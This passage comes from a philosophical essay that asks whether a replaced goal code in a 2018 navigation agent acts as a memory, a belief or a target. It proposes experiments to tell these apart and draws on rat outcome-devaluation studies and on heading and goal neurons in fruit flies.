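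But where a code came from does not determine how it is used. A shopper who copies last week's receipt to make this week's list has a record of past purchases, but uses it to decide what to buy. The policy network may likewise use the code only as a guide to where to go next. The goal never moved within an episode, so it was always still where the agent had found it, and the task gave the network no reason to treat the arrival as past.

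A defender of the memory reading can answer that a memory doesn't have to represent the past as past. Experimenters say that a rat remembers the platform in a water maze if it searches in the right place, without testing whether the rat thinks of its earlier swims as past. By the same standard, an agent that stores information at one time and uses it later has a memory.

The answer is fair, but it supports only a weak version of the memory reading. The fake code was also a record of a real event, since the agent had visited *q*. "I was at *q*" would have been true, and only "I found the goal at *q*" was false, but the 256 numbers don't distinguish a visit that ended at the goal from one that didn't. The fake code was about the goal only because the team put it in the goal input. The memory reading is therefore correct about where the true code came from, but it leaves open whether the agent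 uses a code as a belief or as a target.

### The code as a belief

The case for belief is that the replacement changed only the supposed location of the goal. Training had rewarded the agent for reaching the hidden goal, wherever it was, and the team froze the weights before the run began. If the agent has anything like a desire, it came from that training, and the replacement did not change it. Similarly, a patient who hears that the doctor's surgery has moved will go to the new address without wanting anything new.

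Chalmers describes a similar experiment. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they changed the activity to represent a white tile on a square instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers takes this as evidence that the network has a belief-like state about the board. The rules did not change, so it is natural to say that the network was still playing Othello but had the board wrong. On the belief reading, the 2018 agent was likewise still looking for the goal but had its location wrong.

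Direction of fit supports the same conclusion. The agent cannot move the goal, so if the code doesn't match the goal's location, only the code can change, and the copying rule changes it when the agent next reaches the goal. The agent also scores fewer points when its code is for the wrong place, so by the standard of training the error is in the code.

The strongest objection to calling the code a belief is that evidence can do so little to alter it. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) distinguishes belief from acceptance, a notion taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A builder may accept that a beam will fail, and plan for it, while thinking that it will probably hold. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to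 another, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake. When the agent reached *q*, it found no goal and got no points, but the copying rule can only write a code when the agent finds the goal, not erase one when it doesn't. Smith's test also counts against belief, because the code persists when the world does not match it.

One reply is that the belief belongs to the whole agent, not to a single input. Someone who finds a mistake in a printed map may stop trusting it, even though the map hasn't changed. Similarly, the policy network could have responded to the missing reward by relying less on the code, but we can't tell whether it did without knowing how long the agent circled.

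Another reply is that a stored code was never out of date during training. This would explain why the agent lacked a response to contrary evidence, but not show that it had one. The belief reading therefore holds only if the reply about the whole agent succeeds.

Friedman and Duede also list four conditions for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024. The goal code does well on two of them. It is accurate, since outside the experiment a non-zero code comes from the goal's true location, and it guides behaviour. The third, uniformity, requires beliefs to occur across different domains, but the goal code covers only one subject. The fourth, coherence, hardly applies. The input holds either the code for one place or a row of zeros, so it cannot represent "the goal is not at *q*" or "the goal is at *p* or *q*", and it contains nothing else that a code could contradict. So the code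 is at best a very limited kind of belief.

### How a study of language models separates beliefs from goals

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) count the location of a goal among an agent's beliefs. Their agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to navigate square grids of 7 to 15 cells a side. It received each grid as text showing all the walls, the goal and its own position. The prompt also gave the aim of reaching the cell marked G in as few steps as possible.

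Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict what each cell of the grid contained from the model's internal activity. The decoder was right for around 70% of cells, and its predicted goal location was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids. They treat the decoded map as the model's beliefs about its surroundings and test whether the model's moves made sense given those beliefs. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

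The figures support this conclusion only moderately. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, a higher share than on the decoded map. The model also had only four possible moves, and often more than one was good, so a mistaken move will sometimes look sensible on a wrong map by chance.

They also replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs, but replacing it in all layers at once always did. Replacing the activity in every layer is close to giving the model a different grid, so the result shows that the information affects the move but not where in the model it has that effect. The goal-code replacement has a similar limitation, because it changed an input and left the network's inner workings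 alone.

None of these results tests whether "belief" is the right word for the model's representation of the goal's location. A model with an accurate map and the wrong target would also head for the wrong cell. The word is natural in this study because the prompt gives the aim separately from the location, so a researcher could change either the instruction or the position of G without changing the other. The 2018 agent receives no such instruction, so if it has the aim of reaching the goal, that aim exists only in its weights.

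Even in the language model, the instruction did not fully determine what the agent pursued. In one maze, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The key looks more like a second target, because a false belief about the location of G would not explain this behaviour.

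### The code as a target

The policy network moves the agent toward whatever place the goal code specifies. In this respect the goal code works like the setting on a thermostat, which Chalmers uses as an example of a very simple system with both representations and goals. A thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a target of 70. The agent's current code corresponds to the thermometer reading, and its goal code to the dial setting. Turning the dial to 75 changes the thermostat's target without changing its representation of the temperature, and the dial stays at 75 even if the room is cold. The goal code's persistence counted against calling it a belief, but it is what one would expect of a target.

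Chalmers also states the principle that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in a way that will bring that thing about if its beliefs are true. After the replacement, the agent acted in a way that would bring it to *q*, and its estimate of its own location was accurate enough for it to get there. By this principle, it desired to be at *q*.

The principle can also support the belief reading, however, because it does not determine which beliefs the agent has. Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build systems that log an AI's goals and judgements as it runs. Two such logs would fit the agent equally well:

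| Entry | Belief reading | Target reading |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the hidden goal | Be at *q* |
| Judgement about itself | I am at *x* | I am at *x* |
| Judgement about the goal | The hidden goal is at *q* | None |
| Action | Move towards *q* | Move towards *q* |

A short calculation shows why training could not have favoured one over the other. On the belief reading, let P(*y*) be the probability, given the goal code, that the hidden goal is at place *y*. Arriving at *y* then has an expected reward of

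10 × P(*y*)

During training, a non-zero code always came from the goal itself. Ignoring small errors of position, P is therefore 1 at the coded place and 0 everywhere else, so the expected reward is 10 points at the coded place and 0 elsewhere. An agent whose only task was to reach the coded place for 10 points would face the same rewards and so have the same best policy. The two agents would behave differently only if something could lower P at the coded place, such as a search that finds nothing, and nothing did so in training.

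An opponent of the target reading can object that the goal code has a correct value, whereas a dial has no correct setting apart from what its owner wants. In much goal-conditioned training, the experimenter chooses a target and rewards the agent for reaching it, so changing the goal input also changes what counts as success. In the 2018 task, however, success depended on a hidden place in the arena. The real goal stayed there when the team inserted the fake code, so circling *q* was a failure by the standard used to train the agent.

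The reply is that this standard comes from the agent's training, which ended when the team froze the weights. After that, reward was only another input. If a desire is a current disposition to act, the agent desired to go to *q*, because that is what it was disposed to do.

This disagreement is part of a wider one about what determines the content of an internal state. Chalmers describes two kinds of principle. Under information principles, content depends on what the state correlates with, and some versions count the correlations that held while the system was learning. In training, codes in the goal input correlated with the goal's location, so on those versions the fake code misrepresented the goal as being at *q*. Under use principles, content depends on how the state affects later processing and behaviour, and the fake code took the agent to *q*. Chalmers notes that theories based on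 use often leave content indeterminate, and that philosophers increasingly combine the two kinds of principle.

"Target" is a better word for the code than "intention". Friedman and Duede list a directive function among the features of intention, meaning that an intention serves to bring the world into line with its content. The goal code has something like this function. But intentions also resist reconsideration and have to cohere with a person's other intentions. The goal code is stable only because the copying rule does not change it between arrivals, and the goal input has no room for a second code that could conflict with it.

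### One code with both roles

The belief and target readings each have good evidence because the first concerns whether the code matches the goal's location, and the second concerns whether the agent's location matches the code. If the goal isn't at the place the code specifies, the code has to change, as the detective's list would. If the agent isn't at that place, the agent has to move, and the code is then like the shopper's list.

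Some philosophers recognise states that both describe a situation and direct action, which Ruth Millikan called pushmi-pullyu representations. For example, an ambulance dispatcher who reads out "14 Mill Road" can both inform the crew where the patient is and send them there. If the address is wrong, the crew is misinformed and makes a wasted journey. On this reading, the team's replacement gave the agent both a new destination and a false report about the goal.

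An ambulance crew may know where a patient is but leave the call to another crew, or drive to an address where they know there is no patient. The 2018 agent had no occasion to do either. It had one goal input and one source of reward, and in training every non-zero code indicated both where the goal was and where to go.

The goal code's double role is not trivial, because not every input to a controller both describes something and sets the destination from wherever the agent is. The current code represents the agent's location but does not favour any destination. With the same current code, the agent will go north given one goal code and south given another.

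A more serious objection is that the policy network may separate belief from target even though its input does not. Some of its units might track how likely the goal is to be at the coded place, and others might hold the current destination. Banino and colleagues decoded the distance and direction to the goal from this network, but it would contain both whether the replaced code was a memory, a belief or a target. A separate target would also be harder to look for, because researchers need to know the right answer in each case to train a probe. They know where the goal is, but they have no independent record of what the agent is aiming at. Chalmers argues more generally that probing suits belief-like states and does not obviously extend to goals.

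If someone found such a separation, the goal input would still have both roles, but the agent as a whole would have a belief distinct from its target. Until then, the double-role reading best fits what we know of the design. It explains the copying rule and the journey to *q* without assuming that the policy network learned a distinction its training never required.

### Whether the agent needs any of these terms

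A deflationary view dispenses with the whole choice. On this view the goal code is an argument of a function, in the mathematical sense:

π(*a* | *o*, *h*, *c*, *g*)

The probability of action *a* depends on the current code *c*, the goal code *g*, the policy network's recurrent state *h* and its remaining inputs *o*. When the team changed *g*, the probabilities changed. A deflationist treats *g* as an input to a function, like the 3 in *f*(3), and sees no more reason to ask whether *g* is a belief or a target than to ask the same about the 3.

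Chalmers answers a general form of this argument. He accepts that a purely algorithmic explanation may be possible and will often predict a system's behaviour better. But he argues that people may find it hard to follow, and that it leaves out why the system acted as it did and can miss generalisations.

The first of these points has little force for the 2018 agent, because its goal-conditioned policy can be described in a sentence or two. The point about generalisations is stronger. An observer who treats *g* only as a list of 256 numbers can't tell where the agent will go. If the observer takes the numbers to stand for a place, a simple rule predicts where the agent will go for every goal code it is likely to receive. This justifies saying that the code represents a place, but a deflationist can accept that without adding "belief" or "target". For the one run that the team published, neither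 word helps to predict anything that the simple rule does not.

Whether the agent could have beliefs or desires at all depends on the theory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews the main ones. Some define these states by dispositions to act and think, or by whether attributing them makes good sense of a system's behaviour. Many such theories would allow systems simpler than language-using agents to have beliefs and desires. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences. On a hedonic theory, which ties desire to pleasure, a system that cannot be conscious apparently cannot desire anything. Someone who combined a hedonic theory of desire with an undemanding theory of belief could say that the replacement gave the agent a false belief but changed no desire, because the agent never had one.

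Chalmers suggests that researchers can avoid this dispute by defining generalised attitudes, which play the roles of belief and desire in explaining behaviour but do not require a mind. These attitudes can have map-like contents as well as sentence-like ones, which suits a position code. Even a thermostat has goals in this sense, and researchers can ask which generalised attitude the goal code involves without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

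The deflationist can still ask what difference the answer makes. Friedman and Duede argue that examining a network's internals cannot settle such questions alone, because telling a belief from an acceptance requires observing behaviour in many contexts, with different evidence and different stakes. The replacement was a single intervention in one arena, and the stakes did not change. If the agent would follow its goal code in the same way regardless of what it found at the coded place or stood to gain by going there, the choice between "belief" and "target" is largely a matter of words. But if repeated failures to find the goal made it follow the code less closely, the deflationary account would be incomplete.

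## Which experiments would tell these readings apart?

A path to *q*, the place the fake goal code came from, fits the memory, belief and target readings equally well. We also can't tell from the path which of the agent's codes someone has changed. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, that any finite stretch of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of mental states. Further experiments could narrow the choice, and the predictions below follow from the readings and the agent's design. Banino and colleagues report none of these tests, and no one appears to have published them for an agent with a replaced goal code.

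### Editing the goal or the agent's own position

Suppose that the agent is in the 2.5 m arena at (0.5, 0.5), measured in metres east and north of the south-west corner, and that the goal is at (2.0, 2.0). An experimenter could send the agent to (2.0, 1.0) in two ways:

| Edit | Place in the current code | Place in the goal code | Vector to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.0, 2.0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
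| Replace the goal code | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.0, 1.0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Shift the current code 1 m north | (0.5, 1.5) | (2.0, 2.0) | (1.5, 0.5) |

Both edits give the same vector. If the experimenter keeps up the shift at every step, they also give the same end point. The agent stops when its shifted code matches the goal code, which happens when it is really at (2.0, 1.0). In general, for a position *x*, a goal *g* and a shift *e*,

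(g − e) − x = g − (x + e)

so moving the goal south has the same effect as moving the agent's estimate of itself north. This does not depend on how the policy network finds its direction, since an accurate table of directions would give the same two answers as a subtraction.

The shift would be harder to carry out than the replacement. The position layer also reflects heading, so the experimenters would need a library of recorded codes. At each step, they would pick the code for a place 1 m further north with the same heading. They would also have to keep the agent in the southern 1.5 m of the arena, because any further north the shifted position would lie outside the walls, where the layer has no ordinary code.

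Making each edit only once is one way to tell them apart. The goal code is stored, so a single replacement lasts until the agent next arrives at the goal, and the agent still ends at (2.0, 1.0). The position layer computes a new current code at every step, so a single shift would turn the agent slightly for one step, after which it would head for (2.0, 2.0) again. Shifting the position network's internal state would make the error last longer, because path integration would carry it forward. But visual information reaches that network on about one step in twenty, and the chance of none arriving in 60 steps, or one second, is below 5%, so the agent's path should start towards (2.0, 1.0) and then bend north.

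Another experiment could vary how much information about position the images contain. When the agent is at (0.5, 0.5), the south wall is half a metre away, but the shifted code puts it a metre and a half away. The policy network receives image features at every step, so it could detect this conflict and rely less on the code. A replaced goal code causes no such conflict during the journey, because the goal is invisible and the agent's estimate of its own position is correct. A sustained shift should therefore have less effect when the view is clear than when the images are uninformative, while the effect of a replaced goal code should stay about the same.

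A second stored goal would distinguish these readings most clearly. Suppose the agent has also stored a goal at (1.0, 2.0) and sets off for it. Replacing the code for the original goal should not affect this journey, so the agent should arrive at (1.0, 2.0). A sustained shift in self-position would displace this journey too, and the agent would end at (1.0, 1.0). The 2018 agent can't be tested this way as it stands because it has only one goal input.

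### The value estimate near the fake goal

The value estimate is the easiest to check because the agent already produces it at every step. Experimenters would insert the fake goal code and record the estimate as the agent approaches *q* and while it circles.

If the agent believes that the goal is at *q*, its value estimate should rise as it approaches. The size of the rise follows from the relation between value and distance given earlier, V ≈ γⁿ (10 + V̄), with γ = 0.99. At 29 arrivals per episode, a journey takes about 186 steps. If every journey took that long, V̄, the value of a random new starting point, would be about 1.8 points. The estimate should then climb from roughly 4.3 points at 100 steps from *q* to 11.8 on arrival, and fall when no reward comes. The memory reading gives the same prediction if the network treats goals as staying where it found them.

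An agent can head for a target without expecting reward there. If the code only sets where the agent goes, and the network separately estimates the goal's location, the value estimate could stay highest near *p*, the real goal, and fall as the agent moves away from it. That result would be strong evidence against the belief reading.

A peak at *q* would be much less informative. In training, the agent always received 10 points at the coded place, so the critic would have learned to give high values near it even if the code served only as a target. A fall after arrival may be more informative. If the critic's estimate dropped at *q* and stayed low while the agent kept circling, that would suggest that the code can still work as a target after the network has stopped expecting a reward there.

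### Repeated visits without reward

The experimenters could also make the agent fail repeatedly. They would first remove the real goal and switch off the copying rule. Each time the agent had searched *q* for a while, they would move it to a new starting point, leaving the fake code in place. They would measure how long the agent spends near *q* on each visit.

Someone who believes that the goal is at *q* should become less sure with every failed search. Let P₀ be the initial probability that the goal is at *q*, and *m* the chance of missing it on a visit even though it is there. After *k* failed visits, Bayes' rule gives

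Pₖ = P₀ mᵏ / (P₀ mᵏ + 1 − P₀)

With P₀ at 0.9 and *m* at 0.2, the probability falls to 64% after one visit, 26% after two and 7% after three. On the belief reading, an agent with these expectations should soon look elsewhere. On the memory reading, it should also look elsewhere, but its record of having found the goal at *q* would stay the same. On the target reading, it should keep going to *q*, since an agent can have a place as its destination even if the place is empty.

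The weak point is the starting probability, P₀. If P₀ is 1, as the 2018 agent's training effectively made it, the formula still gives 1 after any number of failures, so even a perfectly rational believer would keep visiting *q* forever. Persistence in the original agent would therefore not show whether the goal code is a belief or a target.

Giving up would be the more interesting outcome, because training never rewarded it. But the agent might simply be navigating worse, since after many failures the policy network's recurrent state could be unlike any that occurred during training.

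Animals can also stop responding for reasons that have little to do with rational belief. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual stimulus because it had signalled food. When each peck cancelled the food, the pecking died out. Once the bird stopped pecking, the stimulus came with food again and the pecking returned. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. Heyes and Dickinson argue that this pattern cannot be rational, since the success of not pecking brought the pecking back. A decline in visits to *q* might likewise have little to do with rational belief.

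A better version of the test would use an agent trained with a goal that sometimes moves after the agent has stored its code. This would give the agent a reason not to rely on a stored code. But the training might create the response the experimenters want to detect, so the result would not show how the original agent used its code.

### Changing what the goal is worth

Another approach is to make the goal worthless without changing the agent's information about it. Researchers in animal learning call this outcome devaluation, and it is a standard way to test whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first demonstration, by Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then paired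 the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. When the rats got the lever back, they pressed it less than rats whose illness had not been paired with the pellets.

The lever delivered nothing during this final test, so the rats had to rely on what they already knew about the lever and the pellets. If it had delivered pellets, they could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. A rat whose pressing is goal-directed should press less, while one whose pressing is a habit triggered by the sight of the lever should continue. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), the result depends partly on training, and rats tend to press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training.

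Many experiments use two outcomes, so that the animal has something else to do. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a version in which rats learned one action for grain pellets and another for sucrose pellets. They then had an hour's free access to one of the foods, which devalued it by making it less attractive. For the next ten minutes they could perform either action, but neither was rewarded. Finally, the researchers measured how much of each food the rats ate, to check that the devaluation had worked.

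To run this test on the navigation agent, experimenters would replace the goal code with the code for *q* and then reduce the reward's value. If the code is a belief or memory about where a reward is, the agent should stop going to *q*, even though it still represents the reward as being there. It should return to *q* once the reward regains its value. If the code is a target in its own right, the agent should go to *q* whatever the reward's value.

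The 2018 agent has no input for the goal's current value, because its reward input contains only the points it has just received. Experimenters could retrain the agent with a worthless goal, but that would change the policy directly, which the unrewarded test in rats is designed to avoid. The agent also has nothing else to pursue, so it would be hard to tell a loss of interest in the goal from a general failure to move.

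A negative result would be hard to interpret even in a better agent, as experiments with rats show. Heyes and Dickinson point out that rats trained while hungry do not adjust their actions for sucrose when they become thirsty, unless they have previously consumed both the sucrose and the food pellets while thirsty. *Animal emotion* reports a similar result for hunger: rats worked harder for a novel food when hungry only if they had tasted it while hungry before. The rats had to learn what the reward was worth in that state. An agent would likewise need to experience each reward at different levels of worth before its failure to adjust could count against the belief reading.

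The part of the journey that experimenters measure also matters. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in sequence for sucrose, with the order varied between rats. An injection of lithium chloride straight after the session, which made the rats ill, reduced the second action the next day but left the first unchanged. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sucrose again after the illness also performed the first action less. The researchers conclude that a learned response to signals of reward influences actions close to the reward, while the value the animal has experienced controls earlier actions. The agent's initial direction would therefore be a better measure than its behaviour in the last few centimetres.

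Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation test for artificial agents, though their aim is to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour, weak goal-directed control and excessive habit. They train one copy of an agent briefly on a task in which responses to cues earn rewards, and train an identical copy for much longer. They then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it has lost its value, and test each copy without feedback.

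Schulz and Scheuber warn that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone "constrains little". Their most informative step is to silence the pathway from cue to response. If the agent then responds to the outcome's value again, a habit had been overriding its goals. This step needs an agent whose habit and goal-directed components the experimenters can tell apart, and nobody has identified such components in the 2018 policy network. Schulz and Scheuber propose this experiment but report no results from it.

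### Using the code for a second task

If the goal code contains information about the goal, the agent should be able to use it for more than walking there. The experimenters could add an output that lets the agent mark a spot on a map of the arena, then ask it to mark where it last found the goal and where the goal is now.

If the goal code is a memory, a fake code for *q* should make the agent mark *q* both as the place where it found the goal and as the place where the goal is now. After several failed visits, the agent should still mark *q* as the place where it found the goal, but no longer as the place where the goal is. If the code is a belief about the present, the fake code should move the agent's answer about where the goal is now to *q*, but its answer about where it found the goal could stay at *p* if the network has kept some record of the earlier arrivals. If the code is a target,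 the agent should walk to *q* without marking it in answer to either question.

This is the only one of the four tests that could clearly separate memory from belief, but it is also the one that training could most easily spoil. The stored code accurately records where the agent found the goal, so an agent trained to answer the questions would learn to use the code for its answers. The experiment would then show that one code can serve two purposes, but not that it was already a memory when the agent used it only for steering. Training a small readout on the frozen policy network would avoid changing the agent, but the readout would be another decoder, and its success would show only that the information is present.

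A partial remedy is to train the agent to answer questions about one kind of goal, then ask it about another kind whose code it has used only for steering. If its answers follow a fake code for the second kind, the ability to answer has transferred. If they don't, the agent may have learned two separate skills.

Researchers who study people combine questions of this sort with devaluation. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a task in which participants tilt a vending machine left or right to obtain different outcomes. They have to answer six questions in a row correctly about which action produces which outcome. They then learn that one outcome is worth fewer credits, and choose between the actions without feedback. If a participant keeps choosing the devalued outcome, ignorance of which action produces it is an unlikely reason. Experimenters would need to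 run the same check on an agent that kept walking to *q* for a worthless reward.

### The smallest agent that could be tested

In the 2018 agent, any change to the information about the goal also changes the destination. The smallest agent that could separate the two needs three additions:

| Part | 2018 agent | Two-goal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | One kind, always 10 points | Food and water, each worth between 0 and 10 points |
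| Signal for what is wanted now | None | Two numbers, the present worth of food and of water |
| Stored places | One goal code | A food code and a water code |

Food and water would be hidden in new places in each episode, and reaching one would update only its own code. How much each is worth would change at random during training, independently of the places. The rest of the agent could stay the same. The report test would also need the extra output, and the test with repeated failures would need training in which food or water sometimes moves.

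An existing agent has part of this design. In *Neural networks with motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained a network to move between four rooms, each with its own resource, such as food or water. The network received its position and its current motivation for each resource. Visiting a room earned points equal to the motivation for its resource and reset that motivation to zero, after which it grew again up to a limit. When the limit was high, the best strategy was to tour all four rooms, which could earn an average of 10/3 points per step, compared with 1 for alternating between two rooms. Networks that received the motivations learned to tour when the limit was high and to alternate when it was low. Of 41 networks trained without the motivations as input, only one learned to tour, although touring was the best strategy in about three quarters of the simulations.

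These results show that a signal for what is wanted can direct a trained network from one place to another without changing its weights. But the resources never moved, so their locations were built into the weights, and the network had no stored place code to replace.

With the two-goal agent, the experimenters could replace the food code with one for a false location while the agent is seeking only water. If the food code is information about where food is, the agent should continue to the water and go to the false location only when it later seeks food. If the code is an unconditional target, the agent should turn towards the false location immediately.

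An agent with unconditional targets could hardly have learned the task, since it has two stored places and can't go to both at once. The target reading is more plausible if the signal works as a switch that selects the more valuable reward, and the agent then goes to whatever place that reward's code represents. To distinguish this from the belief reading, the experimenters need a case where the food's location affects whether the agent goes for food at all.

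Suppose that food is worth 6 points and is 40 steps away, while water is worth 10 points and is 120 steps away. Counting only the next reward, with γ at 0.99, the two journeys are worth

- food: 6 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 4.0
- water: 10 × 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 3.0

so the agent should go for the food. The experimenters then replace the food code with one from a place 120 steps away. The journey to the food is now worth only 6 × 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 1.8, and the agent should go for the water instead. It would have changed its destination to a place whose own code nobody had touched. An agent that used the signal as a switch would have chosen water both before and after the edit.

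A stricter test would make one of the rewards harmful. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of salt, which rats normally avoid at high concentrations but seek out after a salt-free diet. If food suddenly reduced the agent's score, a belief about where the food is should lead the agent to walk around that place on its way to the water. A code that only sets destinations should not produce this detour. The agent would first need to learn about harmful rewards, perhaps with water alone, and a failure to apply that lesson to food would again be ambiguous.

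Doering and colleagues made separate edits of this kind in a network that observes simulated pedestrians and predicts which of 24 places they will go to. The network first infers which kinds of place each pedestrian prefers and which places they believe to be open. Changing the inferred preference shifted the prediction towards places of the preferred kind. Marking a place as closed made the network less likely to predict it as the destination, "though in a complex way". These edits changed an observer's predictions about other agents, so they do not show how an agent would respond to edits of its own codes.

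If the two-goal agent passed all these tests, its stored codes could be called beliefs in a fairly demanding sense. Heyes and Dickinson hold that an action should be explained by mental states only if there is evidence that it rests on a rational combination of a desire and a belief about what the action achieves. The two-goal agent could provide such evidence. The result would not apply to the 2018 agent, because its training never required it to keep belief and desire separate.

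| Test | Memory | Belief | Target | Can the 2018 agent settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | Rises near *q* | Rises near *q*, falls when no reward comes | May stay highest near *p* | Only if the peak stays near *p* |
| Repeated visits without reward | Visits decline, but the record of *q* remains | Visits decline unless the agent is certain of the code | Visits continue | No, because its codes were never out of date in training |
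| Change in worth | Goes to *q* only if the reward there is worth the journey | Goes to *q* only if the reward there is worth the journey | Goes to *q* regardless, or whenever a signal selects it | No, because it has one reward and no signal of its worth |
| Report | Marks *q* as where it found the goal, even after failed visits | Marks *q* as where the goal is now, until visits fail | Walks to *q* but does not mark it | No, because it uses the code only for steering |

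## What happened when place or goal signals were edited in animals and other agents?

Editing an agent's signal for its own position can send it to the same place as editing its goal signal, so experimenters need to know which one they have changed. In fruit flies, separate groups of neurons signal the animal's heading and the direction it is trying to keep, and researchers have changed each signal separately. In rodents, position and goal signals are harder to separate because the cells that signal position also respond to goals.

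### Separate signals for heading and goal in flies

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, studied tethered flies walking on a ball floating on air. A screen around the fly showed one vertical bar, which moved as the fly turned, as the sun or another distant landmark would. With only this cue, a fly often picks a seemingly random direction and keeps to it for hundreds of body lengths, so it has a goal direction but no goal location.

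Mussells Pires and colleagues recorded two groups of neurons. In each group, activity forms a single bump whose position in the brain corresponds to an angle. Earlier work had shown that the bump in the EPG neurons follows the fly's heading, and the researchers suspected that the bump in the FC2 neurons gives the goal direction. While a fly walks steadily towards its goal, heading and goal are the same angle, so neither bump moves. To make the two angles differ, the researchers made the bar jump by 90° and held it there for two seconds, which to the fly was like a sudden turn. The EPG bump moved by about 90°, while the FC2 bump on average stayed where it was. The fly then turned back to its old direction.

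These averages come from 14 jumps in five flies for the heading signal and 17 jumps in seven flies for the goal signal. The team counted only jumps after which the fly clearly returned to its earlier direction, because a fly that didn't return might have changed its goal.

The researchers then moved the FC2 bump by using light to activate FC2 neurons at one of two sites, about half the width of the structure apart. The full width covers 360°, so activating each site in turn should make a fly head in directions about 180° apart. In 16 flies, the two directions differed by 166° on average. Ten control flies, whose neurons did not respond to the light, showed no such separation. The flies with responsive neurons also settled on a heading and walked faster once they faced the expected way, so the light did more than make them turn.

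This experiment is the closest animal counterpart to replacing the goal code. In both cases the experimenters imposed a goal signal without changing the estimate of current position or heading, and the animal or agent went where the new signal directed. But the fly's case is easier to interpret. The 2018 agent had to find a hidden goal, so its fake goal code could count as a false belief about where that goal was. A fly that keeps an arbitrary direction is not looking for anything in the experiment, and no direction is correct, so its goal signal cannot be wrong and is naturally called a "target".

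Activating one FC2 site also reduced activity at the others, most strongly at the furthest one. Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that this limits the group to one goal direction at a time. The 2018 agent had a similar limit because it was built with a single goal input.

### How the fly compares the two angles

A third group of neurons, the PFL3 cells, receives both signals. Mussells Pires and colleagues model the activity of each cell as

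f(cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref))

where *H* is the fly's heading, *G* is its goal direction, and H_pref and G_pref are the angles to which the cell responds most. The number *d* sets the relative strength of the goal input, and *f* is a nonlinear function based on recordings from the cells. The model fits the recorded activity closely (R² = 0.95).

The 24 cells form 12 pairs. Both cells in a pair prefer the same goal direction, but their preferred headings lie on either side of it. One cell sends its output to the left side of the brain and the other to the right, and the fly turns towards the side with the greater total activity.

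A simplified version shows why this produces the correct turn. Let *f* be squaring, let θₖ be the preferred goal direction of pair *k*, and let δ be the angle between it and each cell's preferred heading. With angles measured clockwise, the totals for the two sides are

R = Σₖ [cos(H − θₖ + δ) + d cos(G − θₖ)]²

L = Σₖ [cos(H − θₖ − δ) + d cos(G − θₖ)]²

The 12 preferred directions are evenly spaced, so most terms cancel when one total is subtracted from the other, leaving

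R − L = 24 d sin δ sin(G − H)

This is zero when the fly faces its goal, positive when the goal is to its right, and negative when it is to its left. The nonlinear step is essential because if *f* passed the sum on unchanged, both totals would be zero whatever the goal. With the function based on real cells, the model's resting direction matched the goal with a standard deviation of 0.06°.

The turn depends only on *G* − *H*, so moving the goal signal 90° clockwise has the same immediate effect as moving the heading signal 90° anticlockwise.

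Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, changed the heading signal. They engineered the neurons that carry turning speed to the EPG neurons so that a puff of the chemical ATP would activate them. The puff made the EPG bump jump even though the fly had not turned. The fly typically then turned in the direction that would bring the bump back by the shortest path. In 40% of trials, the bump returned to its original position.

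A fly that completes this correction has turned away from its real course, although its heading signal is the same as before. Without brain recordings, an observer could mistake the turn for a change of goal. The evidence is modest because the comparison of turning directions is based on 53 trials in four flies, and the researchers had to infer the goal direction from how steady the heading signal had been before the puff.

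### Where the fly stores its goal

The activity of FC2 neurons may signal a goal that the fly stores in another form. Mussells Pires and colleagues saw the FC2 bump sometimes drift while the fly's longer-term goal appeared unchanged. They suggest that the memory of the goal could lie in the strengths of the connections onto these neurons, or in a molecular change inside them that their activity does not show.

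Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, give another reason to think so. Their flies lived on the ball for at least two weeks, and many walked tens to hundreds of metres in one preferred direction. They corrected for sudden rotations of the scene and resumed the same direction in the morning. FC2 activity falls as a fly slows down, so it seems poorly suited to storing a direction overnight.

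In the 2018 agent, the same 256 numbers stored the goal and steered the agent, so replacing them left no true copy in the goal input to return to. If a fly's stored direction is separate from its FC2 activity, moving the bump in that activity need not erase the memory, and the fly could return to its old direction once the light is off.
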